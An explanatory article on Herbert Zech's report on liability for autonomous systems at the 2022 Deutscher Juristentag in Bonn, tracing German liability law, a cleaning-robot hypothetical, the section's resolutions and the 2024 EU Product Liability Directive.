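# Herbert Zech's AI liability report at the 73rd Deutscher Juristentag, Bonn 2022

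## The Juristentag and German liability law in 2022

The Deutscher Juristentag (djt) is a congress of German lawyers that debates and votes on proposals for law reform. It normally meets every two years, in a different city each time. Its 73rd meeting was in Bonn in September 2022, where the civil law section discussed who should pay when a digital autonomous system causes harm. Such systems are controlled by software, and neither the maker nor the user fully determines their decisions in advance. Examples are self-driving cars and robots that continue learning after they are sold. The section worked from a report by the law professor Herbert Zech.

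Liability in German law depends mostly on wrongdoing or a defective product. A system that determines its own behaviour can injure someone without any obvious wrongdoing or defect. The Juristentag section had to decide whether such cases needed new rules or whether courts could resolve them under the existing ones.

### How a section reaches its resolutions

In 1860, lawyers founded the association that organizes the congress. It dissolved itself in 1933, when the National Socialists took power, and was refounded in 1949. According to the Deutscher Juristentag's *djt at a glance*, it has about 5,000 members from all the legal professions, and law students may join too.

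The Deutscher Juristentag (2024) describes its procedure in the programme for its Stuttgart meeting. Members suggest topics, and the standing committee, an elected board of 24 lawyers, chooses among them. The committee also appoints someone to write each report, usually a university professor, who works without pay. Members receive the reports some months before the meeting. The association picks speakers, usually three, from different branches of the profession to respond with talks at the meeting. Anyone present may then join the discussion, including students and non-lawyers.

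Only members of the association can vote, a right that the Deutscher Juristentag's *Pandemie und Recht* (2020) lists among the benefits of joining. Each section's board drafts a provisional list of resolutions from the report and the talks. The report's author and the speakers sit on that board with the chair, the deputy chair and the secretary, so they help word the resolutions on their own ideas. Participants can propose changes and additions from the floor. The members vote on the final list at the end of the second day, and on the third day the sections present their results to one another and to the press. The association later publishes the resolutions with the talks and a verbatim record of the discussion.

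Resolutions are non-binding recommendations, which can address the German legislature, the EU legislature or the courts. Their influence is hard to measure. The association reports "considerable attention" from the responsible legislative bodies, and according to *Der Ortsausschuss des 73. Deutschen Juristentages in Bonn nimmt seine Arbeit auf* (2021), a press release from the Landgericht Bonn, the host city's regional court, the recommendations repeatedly end up in legislation. Neither gives a count, and both had reason to speak well of the congress (the court's president chaired the local organising committee).

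The votes are at least not a formality, since members do reject proposals. At the September 2026 meeting, a majority wanted less examination material in legal education but refused to move control of the state examinations to the universities, according to beck-aktuell's *Abstimmung auf Deutschem Juristentag* (2026). Proposals also failed in Bonn, where the section on the judiciary voted down independent commissions for filling judicial posts, as Koster (2022) noted in the business law weekly *Betriebs-Berater*.

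### From Hamburg to Bonn

The association had planned the 73rd Juristentag for Hamburg, from 16 to 18 September 2020, but the pandemic made a congress of the usual size impossible. It instead held a one-day forum on the pandemic and the law on 18 September, with two panel discussions and a live stream. Only a few participants were in the hall, according to the Hanseatische Rechtsanwaltskammer Hamburg's *Tagungen* (2021). The forum had no sections and passed no resolutions on the topics the association had announced in 2019. The association kept those topics, and the number 73, for the congress in Bonn.

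The Bonn meeting ran from 21 to 23 September 2022. Between 1,400 and 1,500 people attended, according to *Der djb beim 73. Deutschen Juristentag* (Grasse 2022), an account for the German women lawyers' association. Earlier meetings had drawn 2,500 to 3,500. About a quarter of the participants were students or trainee lawyers. They could speak in the discussions, but those who had not joined the Juristentag association could not vote.

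Six sections met in parallel, on subjects from old-age pensions to the sustainable city. The volume of reports by Zech, Steinmeyer and colleagues gives the civil law section's question as "Decisions of digital autonomous systems: are rules on responsibility and liability advisable?" (in translation). Zech's report takes up 112 pages of that volume. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, chaired the section, and the printed proceedings of the Deutscher Juristentag list Renata Jungo Brüngger, Ina Ebert and Thomas Riehm as its speakers.

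The section almost certainly voted on Thursday 22 September. The Deutscher Juristentag's (2022) programme for Bonn scheduled the economic law section's final discussion and vote for 14:00 to 18:00 that day, and under the association's usual timetable all sections vote in the same slot. Friday 23 September, the date on the press release with the section chairs' closing remarks, was set aside for presenting results.

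The members in Bonn voted before the European Commission's proposal for a directive on AI liability was available. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the German federal states, printed the proposal, *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), on 29 September, a week after the vote.

### The law in force

In September 2022, an injured person in Germany could base a claim on four kinds of liability. They differed in who could be held liable and, above all, in what the injured person had to prove.

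Fault liability is the general rule. Under section 823(1) of the Civil Code (BGB), anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property must pay for the damage. The injured person must prove the injury, the breach of a duty of care, the causal link between them, and fault. German courts expect whoever creates a source of danger to take the precautions a prudent person would think sufficient, but not to protect against every conceivable accident. A firm that buys a suitable machine, follows the manual and monitors the machine has usually met this duty.

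Producer liability grew out of the same provision. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided the case of a poultry farmer who had her hens vaccinated against fowl pest and lost more than 4,000 of them to the disease because the vaccine was faulty. The court reversed the burden of proof because she could not find out what had gone wrong in the manufacturer's plant. Once the injured person shows that a defect from the manufacturer's own sphere caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. Later decisions extended this reversal to the breach of duty, but the injured person must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm. After the sale, manufacturers must also monitor how their products behave in use and warn of dangers that come to light.

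Product liability goes back to Directive 85/374/EEC, which the EU's predecessor adopted in 1985 and which Germany carried out with its Product Liability Act (ProdHaftG), in force since 1990. Fault plays no part in it. Article 4 of the Directive leaves three things for the injured person to prove:

- the damage,
- the defect,
- the causal relationship between defect and damage.

A product is defective under Article 6 when it lacks the safety that people may reasonably expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and the time when it came onto the market. Article 7 gives the manufacturer several defences. It is not liable if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of that time (a "development risk"). The Directive defines products as movable things and electricity.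 Whether software on its own counts as a product had long been disputed, and in 2022 the Bonn meeting asked the EU legislature to clarify this.

Strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung) requires neither fault nor a defect. It attaches to a source of danger, on the reasoning that a person allowed to run something dangerous for their own benefit should also pay for the harm it causes. The best-known example is section 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), which makes the keeper of a motor vehicle liable if the vehicle injures somebody while in operation. Against a pedestrian's claim, the keeper's main defence is force majeure. In exchange, the Act caps liability for personal injury in an ordinary accident at 5 million euros. Other statutes impose strict liability for railways, aircraft, nuclear plants and certain drugs. The Federal Court of Justice has consistently refused to extend strict liability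 to new dangers by analogy and leaves that step to the legislature.

Under German law in 2022, victims could claim against a car's keeper much more easily than against its manufacturer. A text from the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, the German congress on traffic law, for its January 2023 meeting illustrates the difference. It considers a distant future in which autonomous cars are so safe that the keeper's strict liability is no longer justified and the manufacturer's liability replaces it. Claiming against the manufacturer must then be no harder than claiming against the keeper is today.

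### A visitor and a cleaning robot

A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A shopping centre runs a self-learning cleaning robot that adjusts its routes based on what it encountered on earlier rounds. The robot turns unexpectedly and knocks down a visitor, who breaks a hip. Her lost earnings and compensation for pain and suffering total 40,000 euros. Nobody can show that there was an error in the programming or that the centre supervised the robot carelessly.

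She cannot sue the robot because it has no legal personality and no assets, though the section debated the idea of an "electronic person", among others. The possible defendants are the centre that operates the robot, the manufacturer and perhaps a separate software supplier.

She would start her claim against the centre with section 823(1), which requires her to prove a breach of duty. The centre might have breached its duty by choosing an unsuitable model, skipping maintenance, or running the robot during busy hours against the manual's advice, but on the facts she can prove none of this. Showing that the robot hit her is not enough. German courts sometimes infer carelessness from the typical course of events, as when a driver runs into the car in front, but this inference requires common experience, and there is little of that for a machine that changes its own behaviour.

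Two other legal routes would improve her position somewhat. If a human cleaner had knocked her down, section 831 BGB would presume that the centre had chosen or supervised its employee badly, and the centre would have to prove otherwise. Some scholars wanted to apply this rule to autonomous machines by analogy, but no settled case law did so. The second route is contract law, under which a business owes protective duties to people who come in to buy, even before they buy anything. Once a breach is established, section 280 BGB requires the business to prove that it was not at fault. In 1976 the Federal Court of Justice applied such duties in favour of a girl who had slipped on a vegetable leaf in a supermarket. It is less certain whether a shopping centre owes them to a visitor who comes to deal with the shops inside. Under either route, the centre can still defeat the claim if its maintenance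 logs and a trained attendant convince the court that it took proper care.

Strict liability would spare her all this, but it does not apply because no statute on the list covers cleaning robots. The Road Traffic Act covers only motor vehicles, and section 8 in any case exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour, unless they have an autonomous driving function as the Act defines it. If a car had hit her in the centre's car park, its keeper would owe her the 40,000 euros whether or not anyone had made a mistake.

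The manufacturer is the more promising defendant. A robot with its software built in is a movable thing, so the Product Liability Act applies, and she need not show that anyone was careless. She must show that the robot was defective, and most of the argument would be about this, because a robot can be defective even without a programming error. Her lawyer would say that the public may expect a cleaning robot never to run people over. The manufacturer would reply that no machine moving among people avoids every collision, and that the robot was as safe as comparable robots, or safer than a person driving a cleaning machine. No court had settled which comparison counts for a learning system.

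European case law gave her limited help with proof. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur*, a 2017 vaccine case, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed national courts to infer a defect from serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, but ruled out fixed presumptions that would relieve the injured person of the burden of proof under Article 4. A judge might therefore infer a defect from a sudden, violent turn with no obstacle in sight, but would not have to, and an unexplained accident with one robot is weak evidence.

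Even if she gets past that point, the manufacturer can still argue that the robot was safe on delivery and learned the dangerous behaviour later, in the centre. The natural answer is that a robot able to learn dangerous behaviour was badly designed from the start. The manufacturer can then raise the development risk defence, arguing that nobody could have foreseen this particular behaviour. It would have to prove this, which would not be easy. In a 2009 decision about a misfiring airbag, the Federal Court of Justice considered the general risk of the chosen design rather than whether the specific fault was discoverable. Engineers know that learning systems can behave in ways nobody planned. So although this defence received a great deal of attention in the debate about AI, it seems a smaller obstacle in her case than proving a defect.

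Producer liability under section 823(1) adds little for her, since she must again prove a defect. Her claim would be stronger if other robots of the same model had already knocked people down and the manufacturer had given no warning, because that would breach its duty to monitor its products and warn of dangers. But she would first have to find out about those incidents, and German civil procedure has no general pre-trial disclosure of the American kind. The centre or the manufacturer also holds the robot's logs.

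A separate software firm would be the hardest defendant to hold liable. If it delivered the learning program over the internet, the injured person would first have to persuade the court that the program is a product, and then prove that the defect was in the program rather than in the sensors or the brakes.

On these facts, she would most likely bear the 40,000 euros herself. The claim against the centre fails without proof of a breach. The claim against the manufacturer is arguable, but it depends on a judge being willing to infer a defect from the accident, probably after an expensive expert opinion. A claimant who loses in a German civil court also pays the court fees and the other side's statutory lawyers' fees, as well as her own lawyers' fees.

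## Zech's report and the replies of the three speakers

Herbert Zech is a professor of civil law and technology law at Humboldt University in Berlin and has a degree in biology. His report for the Juristentag came out in 2020. In it he recommended strict liability for manufacturers of robots that learn or exchange data with other machines, and for firms whose main business is running such robots.

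The Juristentag gave no reasons for its 2022 resolutions, so the justice ministries of the German states looked for them in Zech's report. *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), by Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of those ministries, summarizes the report step by step. Zech made much of the same argument in shorter papers from 2020 and 2021, where he also discussed insurance and the legal status of machines.

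### Robotics, learning and networking

Zech started from the idea that liability can reduce accidents only if the person who has to pay can influence the risk. He therefore looked at how newer digital systems affect that influence, and found that robotics, learning and networking each affect it differently.

Zech uses "robotics" to mean software coupled to sensors and moving parts. A conventional program gives information to a person, who decides what to do with it, but a robot can injure someone without a person acting in between. This can happen more often as more robots work in shops and streets. The injuries themselves are familiar, though, and Zech thought that section 823(1) BGB, the general rule on fault liability, could in principle deal with them.

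Learning causes more trouble because the programmer of a learning system no longer writes all the rules it follows. The system derives some of them from data. The programmer therefore has less influence on its behaviour, and whoever trains it has more. The trainer may be the manufacturer, the customer or a separate firm. *Risiken digitaler Systeme* (Zech 2020), a longer version of the report's technical chapter, contrasts how classical programs and artificial neural networks hold information. In a classical program every symbol has an assigned meaning, so an expert can look for the instruction behind an accident. An artificial neural network has no clearly defined level of symbols and holds what it has learned in its structure.

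This makes a fault claim difficult. Nobody could foresee exactly what the system would do, so it is hard to say that anyone was careless. Even if someone was, that is hard to prove, because experts may be unable to reconstruct after the accident what the system had learned or why it acted as it did.

When machines are networked, the cause of an accident may lie outside the machine that does the damage. A self-driving car that plans its route with data from other vehicles can crash because one of them sent false data, either by mistake or because it was attacked. The injured person can still identify the car that hit her, its manufacturer and its keeper. But if the false data could have come from any of several dozen sources, the party at fault can disappear in the crowd, as Zech put it. If the manufacturer and the operator did everything they should have, and she cannot prove who sent the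 data, a claim based on fault will fail.

### What courts could do without new legislation

Zech saw some use in the existing law. Courts could specify duties to program, train and supervise a system carefully, and he insisted that a learning system can be defective like any other product. For example, a robot is defective if its programmer sets no adequate limits on what it can learn and lets it keep learning in use without safeguards. A networked product with poor protection against attacks is also defective.

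He saw proving when the defect arose as the main obstacle. According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, he wrote that the injured person must prove that the defect already existed when the product came onto the market, which is nearly impossible if the product has been learning ever since. This description of the burden of proof fits producer liability better than the Product Liability Act, which requires the manufacturer to prove the timing.

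Judges could respond by presuming that the product was defective, or that a breach of duty by the manufacturer or the operator caused the harm. Zech thought they might do so by analogy to the presumptions against employers, people who supervise children and those responsible for collapsing buildings (sections 831, 832 and 836 BGB).

He did not object to this as a short-term measure, but he did not think it would be enough. Case law takes years to settle, and until then neither firms nor victims can be sure of their legal position. Judges also know less about a new technology than its developers do, and they decide after the accident, when the danger looks more obvious than it did beforehand. If they respond by setting very high duties of care, they come close to introducing strict liability themselves, a decision that belongs to the legislature.

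Improving product liability would not have satisfied Zech either. In *Liability for AI*, Zech (2021) described product liability as negligence liability in effect. A product is defective only if it falls short of a standard the manufacturer should have met.

### Strict liability under uncertainty

Zech's 2020 essay *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* compares the economic incentives under the different kinds of liability. Fault liability only gives people a reason to take due care. A firm that meets its duties pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to ask whether it should run the machine at all. Under strict liability, the firm pays for those accidents too and has to weigh them against the machine's benefit.

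Suppose a cleaning robot saves its operator 3,000 euros a year, but even with perfect care there is a one-in-ten chance each year of an accident costing 40,000 euros. The expected harm is 4,000 euros a year, which is more than the robot saves. Under fault liability the operator will run it anyway, because visitors bear the expected harm. Under strict liability the operator will switch it off or look for a safer one. If better sensors cost 1,500 euros a year and cut the chance of an accident to one in a hundred, the expected harm falls to 400 euros. Running the robot then produces a net gain of 1,100 euros a year.

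Zech put great weight on who makes this calculation. When a court sets a duty of care, it decides how much risk is acceptable, usually with less knowledge than the developer has. Strict liability leaves the assessment to the people who know the technology best and gives them an incentive to learn more about it. He therefore considered it particularly suitable for technology whose risks nobody fully understands yet.

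He also thought fault liability unfair to bystanders. It encourages potential victims to protect themselves, which works only if they understand the danger and can avoid it. People cannot easily avoid machines that are everywhere. He suggested that the law may have promoted new technology during early industrialisation at the expense of the people the technology injured. He considered that unacceptable today, and also unwise, because people who bear the losses may turn against the technology.

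Some law and economics scholars doubt that strict liability can influence behavior when a risk is unknown, since nobody can weigh a danger they don't know about. Zech answered that such ignorance is a matter of degree, because a developer of something new can at least recognize that it may bring new dangers, and can hold back or investigate further.

A more common objection is that strict liability will deter firms from developing useful inventions. Zech replied that strict liability prohibits nothing, whereas a regulator who knows too little about a technology may have to ban it. He accepted that vague or unlimited liability would deter firms needlessly. The conditions for liability therefore had to be clear, and he favoured caps on the amount so that insurers could calculate the risk.

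The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ had a more fundamental objection. German law reserves strict liability for especially dangerous things, meaning those that cause harm unusually often or cause unusually severe harm. Opacity, learning and networking mostly make it harder to find out what happened, so the working group concluded that the law should make proof easier rather than create a new kind of liability. It added that autonomous systems may well make fewer serious mistakes than people doing the same job.

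This is convincing on networking, which mainly makes it hard to identify who was at fault. It is less convincing against the economic argument, because even perfect evidence would not help a visitor if everybody had taken due care. The economic argument is too broad, however, since it covers every activity that still causes accidents after due care, including cleaning floors with an ordinary machine. Zech singles out learning robots because developers know much more about them than courts do, but this reason will weaken as courts gain experience.

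### The rules he proposed

Zech's proposal in the report has three elements:

- It covers digital systems that learn, are networked, or both, and that directly control hardware.
- Manufacturers of these systems are liable for the harm they cause, without fault and without a defect.
- Operators are liable in the same way, but only if running digital systems is their main business.

The restriction to hardware leaves out software that only gives people information, such as a program that recommends medical treatment. The restriction on operators follows from his starting point about control, since a consumer or small business has less influence on a machine as it becomes more automated. The operator of a fleet of self-driving cars may train the cars and decide how they connect to each other, and can therefore prevent accidents that a private owner cannot.

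Under these rules, the visitor whom the cleaning robot knocked down could recover the 40,000 euros from its manufacturer without proving a defect, because the robot learns and moves. The shopping centre would not be strictly liable, since its main business is letting space to shops. A contractor that cleaned the centre with a fleet of robots would be a borderline case, because a court would have to decide whether its main business was cleaning or running robots.

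The exemption for consumers has a weak point. Zech acknowledged that the strict liability of car keepers in Germany mainly spreads the cost of accidents, and that this can in itself be a reason for strict liability when insurance is compulsory. On that view, a private owner's lack of control need not matter. The members in Bonn voted to include consumers.

Insurance has two roles in the shorter papers. The more conventional one is to make strict liability work. Without it, a company with hardly any capital could run risky machines and go bankrupt after the first serious accident, so Zech suggested compulsory liability insurance or another form of guaranteed cover.

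His more radical idea was an insurance scheme to replace liability, modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. He intended it for a future in which machines are so closely networked that nobody can tell which one caused an accident. Strict liability fails there because it still requires that a particular person's system caused the harm. It may even do some damage if the operator of the machine that hit someone always has to pay, and never the firm that supplied false data.

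Under the scheme, an injured person would only have to show that a machine of a covered type was an essential cause of the harm. Manufacturers and professional operators would pay the contributions, with higher rates for riskier systems and for misconduct. Critics say firms become careless when a common fund pays for their accidents. Zech answered that the insurer could reclaim money from those who had breached their duties, and would be better able than an injured individual to take on a large technology firm in court. He presented the scheme as something to discuss in the long term, and strict liability for clearly defined systems as the medium-term step.

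He saw no need to make machines themselves liable. In the 2020 essay he treated digital systems as tools, however complex and powerful, and thought the law could deal with their use on that basis.

### The Parliament's draft and the 2022 supplement

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, which cannot introduce EU legislation itself, adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose a regulation on AI liability and attached a complete draft. Zech discussed the draft in a supplement to his report, which the Juristentag published for the 2022 Bonn meeting (from page A 117).

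Zech focused on manufacturers and professional operators, but the Parliament focused on operators in general. It compared them to the owners of cars or pets, who also control something that can endanger the public unpredictably. Operators decide whether, where and for what purpose to use a system, and they benefit from it. The Parliament was especially concerned about people injured in public places, who have no contract with the operator.

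Under Article 4 of the draft, operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable for personal injury and property damage. A system counted as high-risk if it had a significant potential to cause harm at random and beyond what people could reasonably expect. Its significance depended on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the system's autonomy and the way the system was used. For certainty, the draft provided for a complete list of these systems in an annex, which the Commission could amend. For all other systems, Article 8 presumed that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise.

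The Parliament left the list empty, although its rapporteur, the German member Axel Voss, had proposed five entries in April 2020: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous cleaning devices for public places. Under his list, the shopping centre would probably have been strictly liable for its cleaning robot, whereas under the adopted draft it could avoid liability by proving that it had taken proper care. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ approved of the deletion, partly because it doubted that cleaning machines were dangerous enough and found the term "autonomous robots" far too vague.

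The draft divided operators into two groups, following a 2019 proposal by an expert group that advised the Commission. Frontend operators, such as the shopping centre, have some control over the risk of using the system. Backend operators also have some control, because they continuously define the features of the technology and provide data and essential support. Many manufacturers would be backend operators because they maintain their software and send out updates. Burchardi, writing in 2022, thought that the definition of a frontend operator probably included ordinary users but should not. Zech did not think it included them.

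Zech and Gerhard Wagner, his Humboldt colleague and chair of the Bonn section, disagreed about which liability rules applied to manufacturers that were also backend operators. Under Article 11 of the draft, the Product Liability Directive took precedence for these manufacturers unless they were also the frontend operator or the only operator. Wagner (2023), in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter*, took this to mean that product liability displaced the new operator liability. Zech argued in the supplement (page A 125) that the two applied side by side.

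If cleaning robots had been on the list, the visitor could have claimed from the shopping centre on either reading. On Zech's reading, she could also have claimed from a manufacturer that regularly updated the robot, without proving a defect. The manufacturer and the centre would then have been jointly liable. On Wagner's reading, she would have had to prove a defect to claim from the manufacturer. If she could not, only the centre would have been liable.

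The word "precedence" fits Wagner's reading better, since it would add little if the claimant could use both sets of rules. Zech's reading gives the firm that writes the updates a better incentive, and both men regarded the manufacturer as the party best able to make a system safer. Wagner therefore rejected the Parliament's focus on operators altogether. He thought it made no sense to increase users' liability just as they were losing their influence over the machine.

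### The speakers and Spindler

The proceedings of the Deutscher Juristentag include the three speakers' talks, each followed by the speaker's theses. The first talk, by Renata Jungo Brüngger, a lawyer on the management board of Mercedes-Benz, is about 25 pages long. The talk by Ina Ebert, a professor with links to Munich and Kiel who works for the reinsurer Munich Re, is eight pages long. The talk by Thomas Riehm, a law professor in Passau, is about 15 pages long.

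Zech's proposal would have made carmakers liable even for cars without a defect, and a reinsurer would want to know whether such liability is predictable enough to insure. The interests of Jungo Brüngger's and Ebert's employers don't show what the two speakers recommended or where they disagreed with Zech. Their theses are on pages K 34 and K 45 of the proceedings. The chapter on the Juristentag by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ covers only Zech's report and the resolutions, not the talks.

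Riehm had taken a position before the meeting. In a footnote to Zech's 2020 essay, a paper by Riehm and Meier is listed among those in favour of strict liability for the users or operators of autonomous systems. Zech listed supporters of strict liability for manufacturers separately and cited his own earlier work on both lists, but Riehm and Meier appear only on the operators' list. Riehm's starting point was therefore probably closer to the Parliament's than to Zech's, although he may have changed his mind before he presented his theses in Bonn (page K 62).

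Gerald Spindler, a law professor in Göttingen, wrote "New liability rules for autonomous systems?" (title translated), the essay in *JuristenZeitung* (2022, page 793) that accompanied the civil law section's topic. According to Zech, Spindler had favoured strict liability for manufacturers in a chapter published in 2019. Zech also cited him on the false incentives that arise when networking hides the real cause of an accident, and cited the same chapter for the point that maximum amounts make strict liability calculable. The chapter predates both Zech's report and the Parliament's draft, so it indicates Spindler's general approach but not his verdict on the proposals put to the Bonn meeting.

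## The votes on manufacturers' liability

The members in Bonn voted to make manufacturers of digital autonomous systems liable for more accidents than German or EU law then covered. Four of their recommendations, which Koster reported, build on liability rules that already existed:

- If a digital autonomous system has caused damage, courts should presume that it was defective and that its manufacturer breached a duty of care.
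- Once a defect is established, courts should presume that it caused the injury.
- The EU legislature should make clear in Article 2 of the Product Liability Directive that the Directive also applies to software.
- The EU legislature should extend liability for digital products to development risks.

Two more resolutions, numbered 6 and 7b in the list by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, call for a new kind of liability. Under resolution 6, manufacturers should be strictly liable even if their product had no defect. Under resolution 7b, special rules for particular systems should impose this liability and vary with the system's autonomy and risk. Only a legislature can introduce it, because the Federal Court of Justice refuses to extend strict liability by analogy.

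In his closing remarks, Wagner called the results "astonishingly progressive" by the Juristentag's standards. He was not a neutral observer, since he had helped to word them as chair, but the description fits at least resolution 6. In his 2023 article in the JuristenZeitung, he nevertheless criticized the section for wanting to tighten the liability of both manufacturers and users.

### The two presumptions

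The members addressed the presumptions to the German courts and limited them to producer liability. Courts have room to develop the law in that area, as they did in the 1968 case of the vaccinated hens. They have much less room under the Product Liability Act because the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out fixed presumptions of that kind in *Sanofi Pasteur*.

Under existing case law, courts reversed the burden of proof only after the injured person had proved that there was a defect and that it had caused the injury. Under the first presumption, the visitor in the shopping centre case would have to prove that the robot knocked her down and that she broke her hip in the fall. The court would then presume the defect and the breach, which are harder to prove.

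The second presumption concerns whether a defect caused the injury. Suppose a robot knocks over a visitor, and an expert finds that its obstacle sensor reacts too slowly. The manufacturer replies that the visitor stepped in front of the robot so suddenly that even a perfect sensor would not have helped. Under the case law of 2022, the visitor had to refute this, whereas with the presumption the manufacturer would have to prove it.

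The manufacturer can rebut both presumptions, and how much the first helps the visitor depends on what a court accepts as a rebuttal. The manufacturer might offer general evidence, such as test reports, compliance with technical standards and an accident rate below that of cleaning machines with human drivers. Any careful manufacturer has such evidence, so if it were enough, manufacturers could rebut the presumption in most cases and the visitor would again have to find a specific fault.

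A court might instead require the manufacturer to explain why this robot turned at this moment. The manufacturer of a learning system will often be unable to do so, and would then be liable for nearly every unexplained accident. This reading suits the purpose of the presumption better, since the visitor's difficulty was that nobody could explain the turn. It would also bring producer liability close to strict liability for the most opaque systems.

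Even with the presumptions, manufacturers would not pay for all the harm their robots cause. If a manufacturer's robots injured ten visitors in a year, at 40,000 euros each, and the logs showed that in six cases the robot was as safe as anyone could reasonably expect, the manufacturer would pay 160,000 euros for the other four. Under strict liability that did not require a defect, it would pay 400,000 euros. The six injured people would bear the difference of 240,000 euros, which is the part of the harm that Zech wanted manufacturers to count when deciding whether to sell a machine at all.

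Road traffic law avoids the dispute because a car's keeper is liable whether the driver or the technology failed (Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag 2023). Under a presumption, the injured person still bears the risk that the manufacturer will rebut it.

### Strict liability without a defect

Resolution 6 follows Zech's report in making manufacturers liable even without a defect. Resolution 7b departs from the report, which proposed one rule for all learning or networked systems that control hardware. The members wanted the legislature to make rules sector by sector instead. The visitor would benefit only if one of those rules covered cleaning robots, and the legislature might well start with more dangerous systems. In the meantime, the presumptions could help her, since they apply to every digital autonomous system.

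The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ rejected manufacturers' liability without a defect even for especially dangerous AI systems, where the members in Bonn wanted it most. The working group thought its position compatible with the Bonn resolutions because both reject a blanket rule for all AI systems, but this overstates their agreement on manufacturers' liability.

The working group mainly argued that a manufacturer does not create a special danger if it sells a safe product and takes every precaution that is objectively necessary by the latest state of science and technology. The Federal Court of Justice already expects manufacturers to take these precautions. Like the Parliament, the working group pointed to the buyer's control over how the system is used. It added that the buyer profits from the system for years, while the manufacturer earns only from the sale.

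The working group also feared that manufacturers could not calculate such liability in advance and might be unable to insure it. It called the idea alien to German law, which makes no manufacturer liable on these terms, even for aircraft or drugs. The Medicines Act comes closest, making drug companies liable without fault, but for side effects only if they exceed what is medically acceptable.

The point about control is serious for a machine that the manufacturer never touches after selling it, but weaker for a robot that depends on regular updates, since the manufacturer continues to shape its behaviour and often to earn from it. The working group recognized this, but would only have extended ordinary, defect-based liability through the support period.

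Wagner noted that a manufacturer can set its prices to match how intensively customers use the system, so the buyer's control over the amount of use is not decisive either. A robot maker could charge by the operating hour and include the expected cost of accidents in the rate. Estimating that cost requires some accident statistics, so the worry about insurance is most justified for a completely new product and less justified with each year the product is on the market.

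The justice ministers of the German states agreed with their working group. In their resolution on its report, they welcomed the fact that the Commission's proposals created no strict liability of this kind for manufacturers or operators.

### The Commission's proposal and the 2024 Directive

The European Commission published its proposal for a new Product Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, six days after the vote, so the resolutions cannot have shaped it. The EU adopted an amended version in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The new Directive matches the members' resolutions on software but is more cautious on the other points.

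| Point | Bonn resolutions | Commission proposal (2022) | Directive (EU) 2024/2853 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Expressly include it | Included (Article 4) | Included (Article 4), with an exception for non-commercial open-source software (Article 2) |
| Presumption of a defect | Whenever an autonomous system has caused damage | In certain situations (Article 9) | In certain situations (Article 10) |
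| Presumption that the defect caused the damage | Once a defect is established | If the damage is typical of the defect, or if proof is too difficult and the link is likely | Essentially the same |
| Development risks | Manufacturers of digital products bear them | Manufacturers keep the defence (Article 10) | Manufacturers keep the defence (Article 11), but member states may make exceptions (Article 18) |
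| Manufacturers' liability without a defect | Yes, sector by sector | No | No |

The rows on presumptions compare rules from different branches of law. The members in Bonn wanted German courts to change fault liability, while the Commission was rewriting the harmonized rules on liability for defective products.

#### Software

Wagner showed that the old Directive's definition of a product was ambiguous. The German version uses movable "things", which the BGB limits to physical objects, while the English word "movables" is more open. The definition also mentions electricity, which could mean that other intangible goods count too, or that electricity is the only exception. The Court of Justice's 2021 judgment in *Krone* made it harder to argue that software was a product. The court held that wrong health advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product, since the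 advice itself was not a physical thing.

The new wording changes little for the manufacturer of the whole robot, because most lawyers already agreed that a manufacturer is liable for the software built into its machine. It matters mainly for the separate software firm, which was the hardest defendant to hold liable in 2022. That firm is now liable as the manufacturer of a component if its program was defective and caused the accident.

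Wagner supported the change but wondered whether it went too far. He would have considered starting with standard software sold like goods and continuing to treat custom-made programs as a service. He also objected that the Commission had put its open-source exception only in the recitals, the explanatory introduction to the Directive. The final version has the exception in Article 2, for free and open-source software that is not developed or supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

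#### Presumptions

The new Directive in principle leaves the burden of proof with the injured person, but Article 9 helps her get the evidence. If she presents facts that make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets. The visitor could therefore ask for the robot's logs. Spindler feared that the Commission's version of this rule would bring American pre-trial discovery to Germany. Wagner thought this fear was unfounded because the Commission had modelled the rule on an existing one for patents and other intellectual property, and because disclosure had to be necessary and proportionate.

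Article 10 then requires the court to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product violates mandatory safety rules that are meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances caused the damage.
- Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

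The visitor's best argument is that the robot obviously malfunctioned when it turned sharply and ran into her. The manufacturer might answer that a learning robot has no fixed behaviour to deviate from. Wagner's reading would help the manufacturer, since he understood this presumption as aimed at products that don't behave as programmed. But a cleaning robot is supposed to clean without running into people, whatever route it takes, so a court should have little trouble calling the turn a malfunction.

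The difference between the Bonn recommendation and the Directive is clearer in a less dramatic accident. Suppose the robot is reversing slowly out of an aisle while a customer steps backwards, and they collide. Nobody knows who moved first. Under the Bonn recommendation, the manufacturer would have to prove that the robot was not defective. Under the Directive, the customer must at least show that a defect is likely, because there was no obvious malfunction, and she will probably lose if the logs are inconclusive.

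Wagner advised against even this last presumption for complex cases. He saw no reason why a defect should still be likely if the product has not malfunctioned or broken a safety rule and the manufacturer has disclosed everything. His objection applies more strongly to the presumption his own section had adopted, which does not require a defect to be likely. The best defence of the Bonn version is that somebody has to bear the cost of an accident nobody can explain, and the manufacturer can spread it over all its customers. But this argument supports strict liability more than a presumption of defect.

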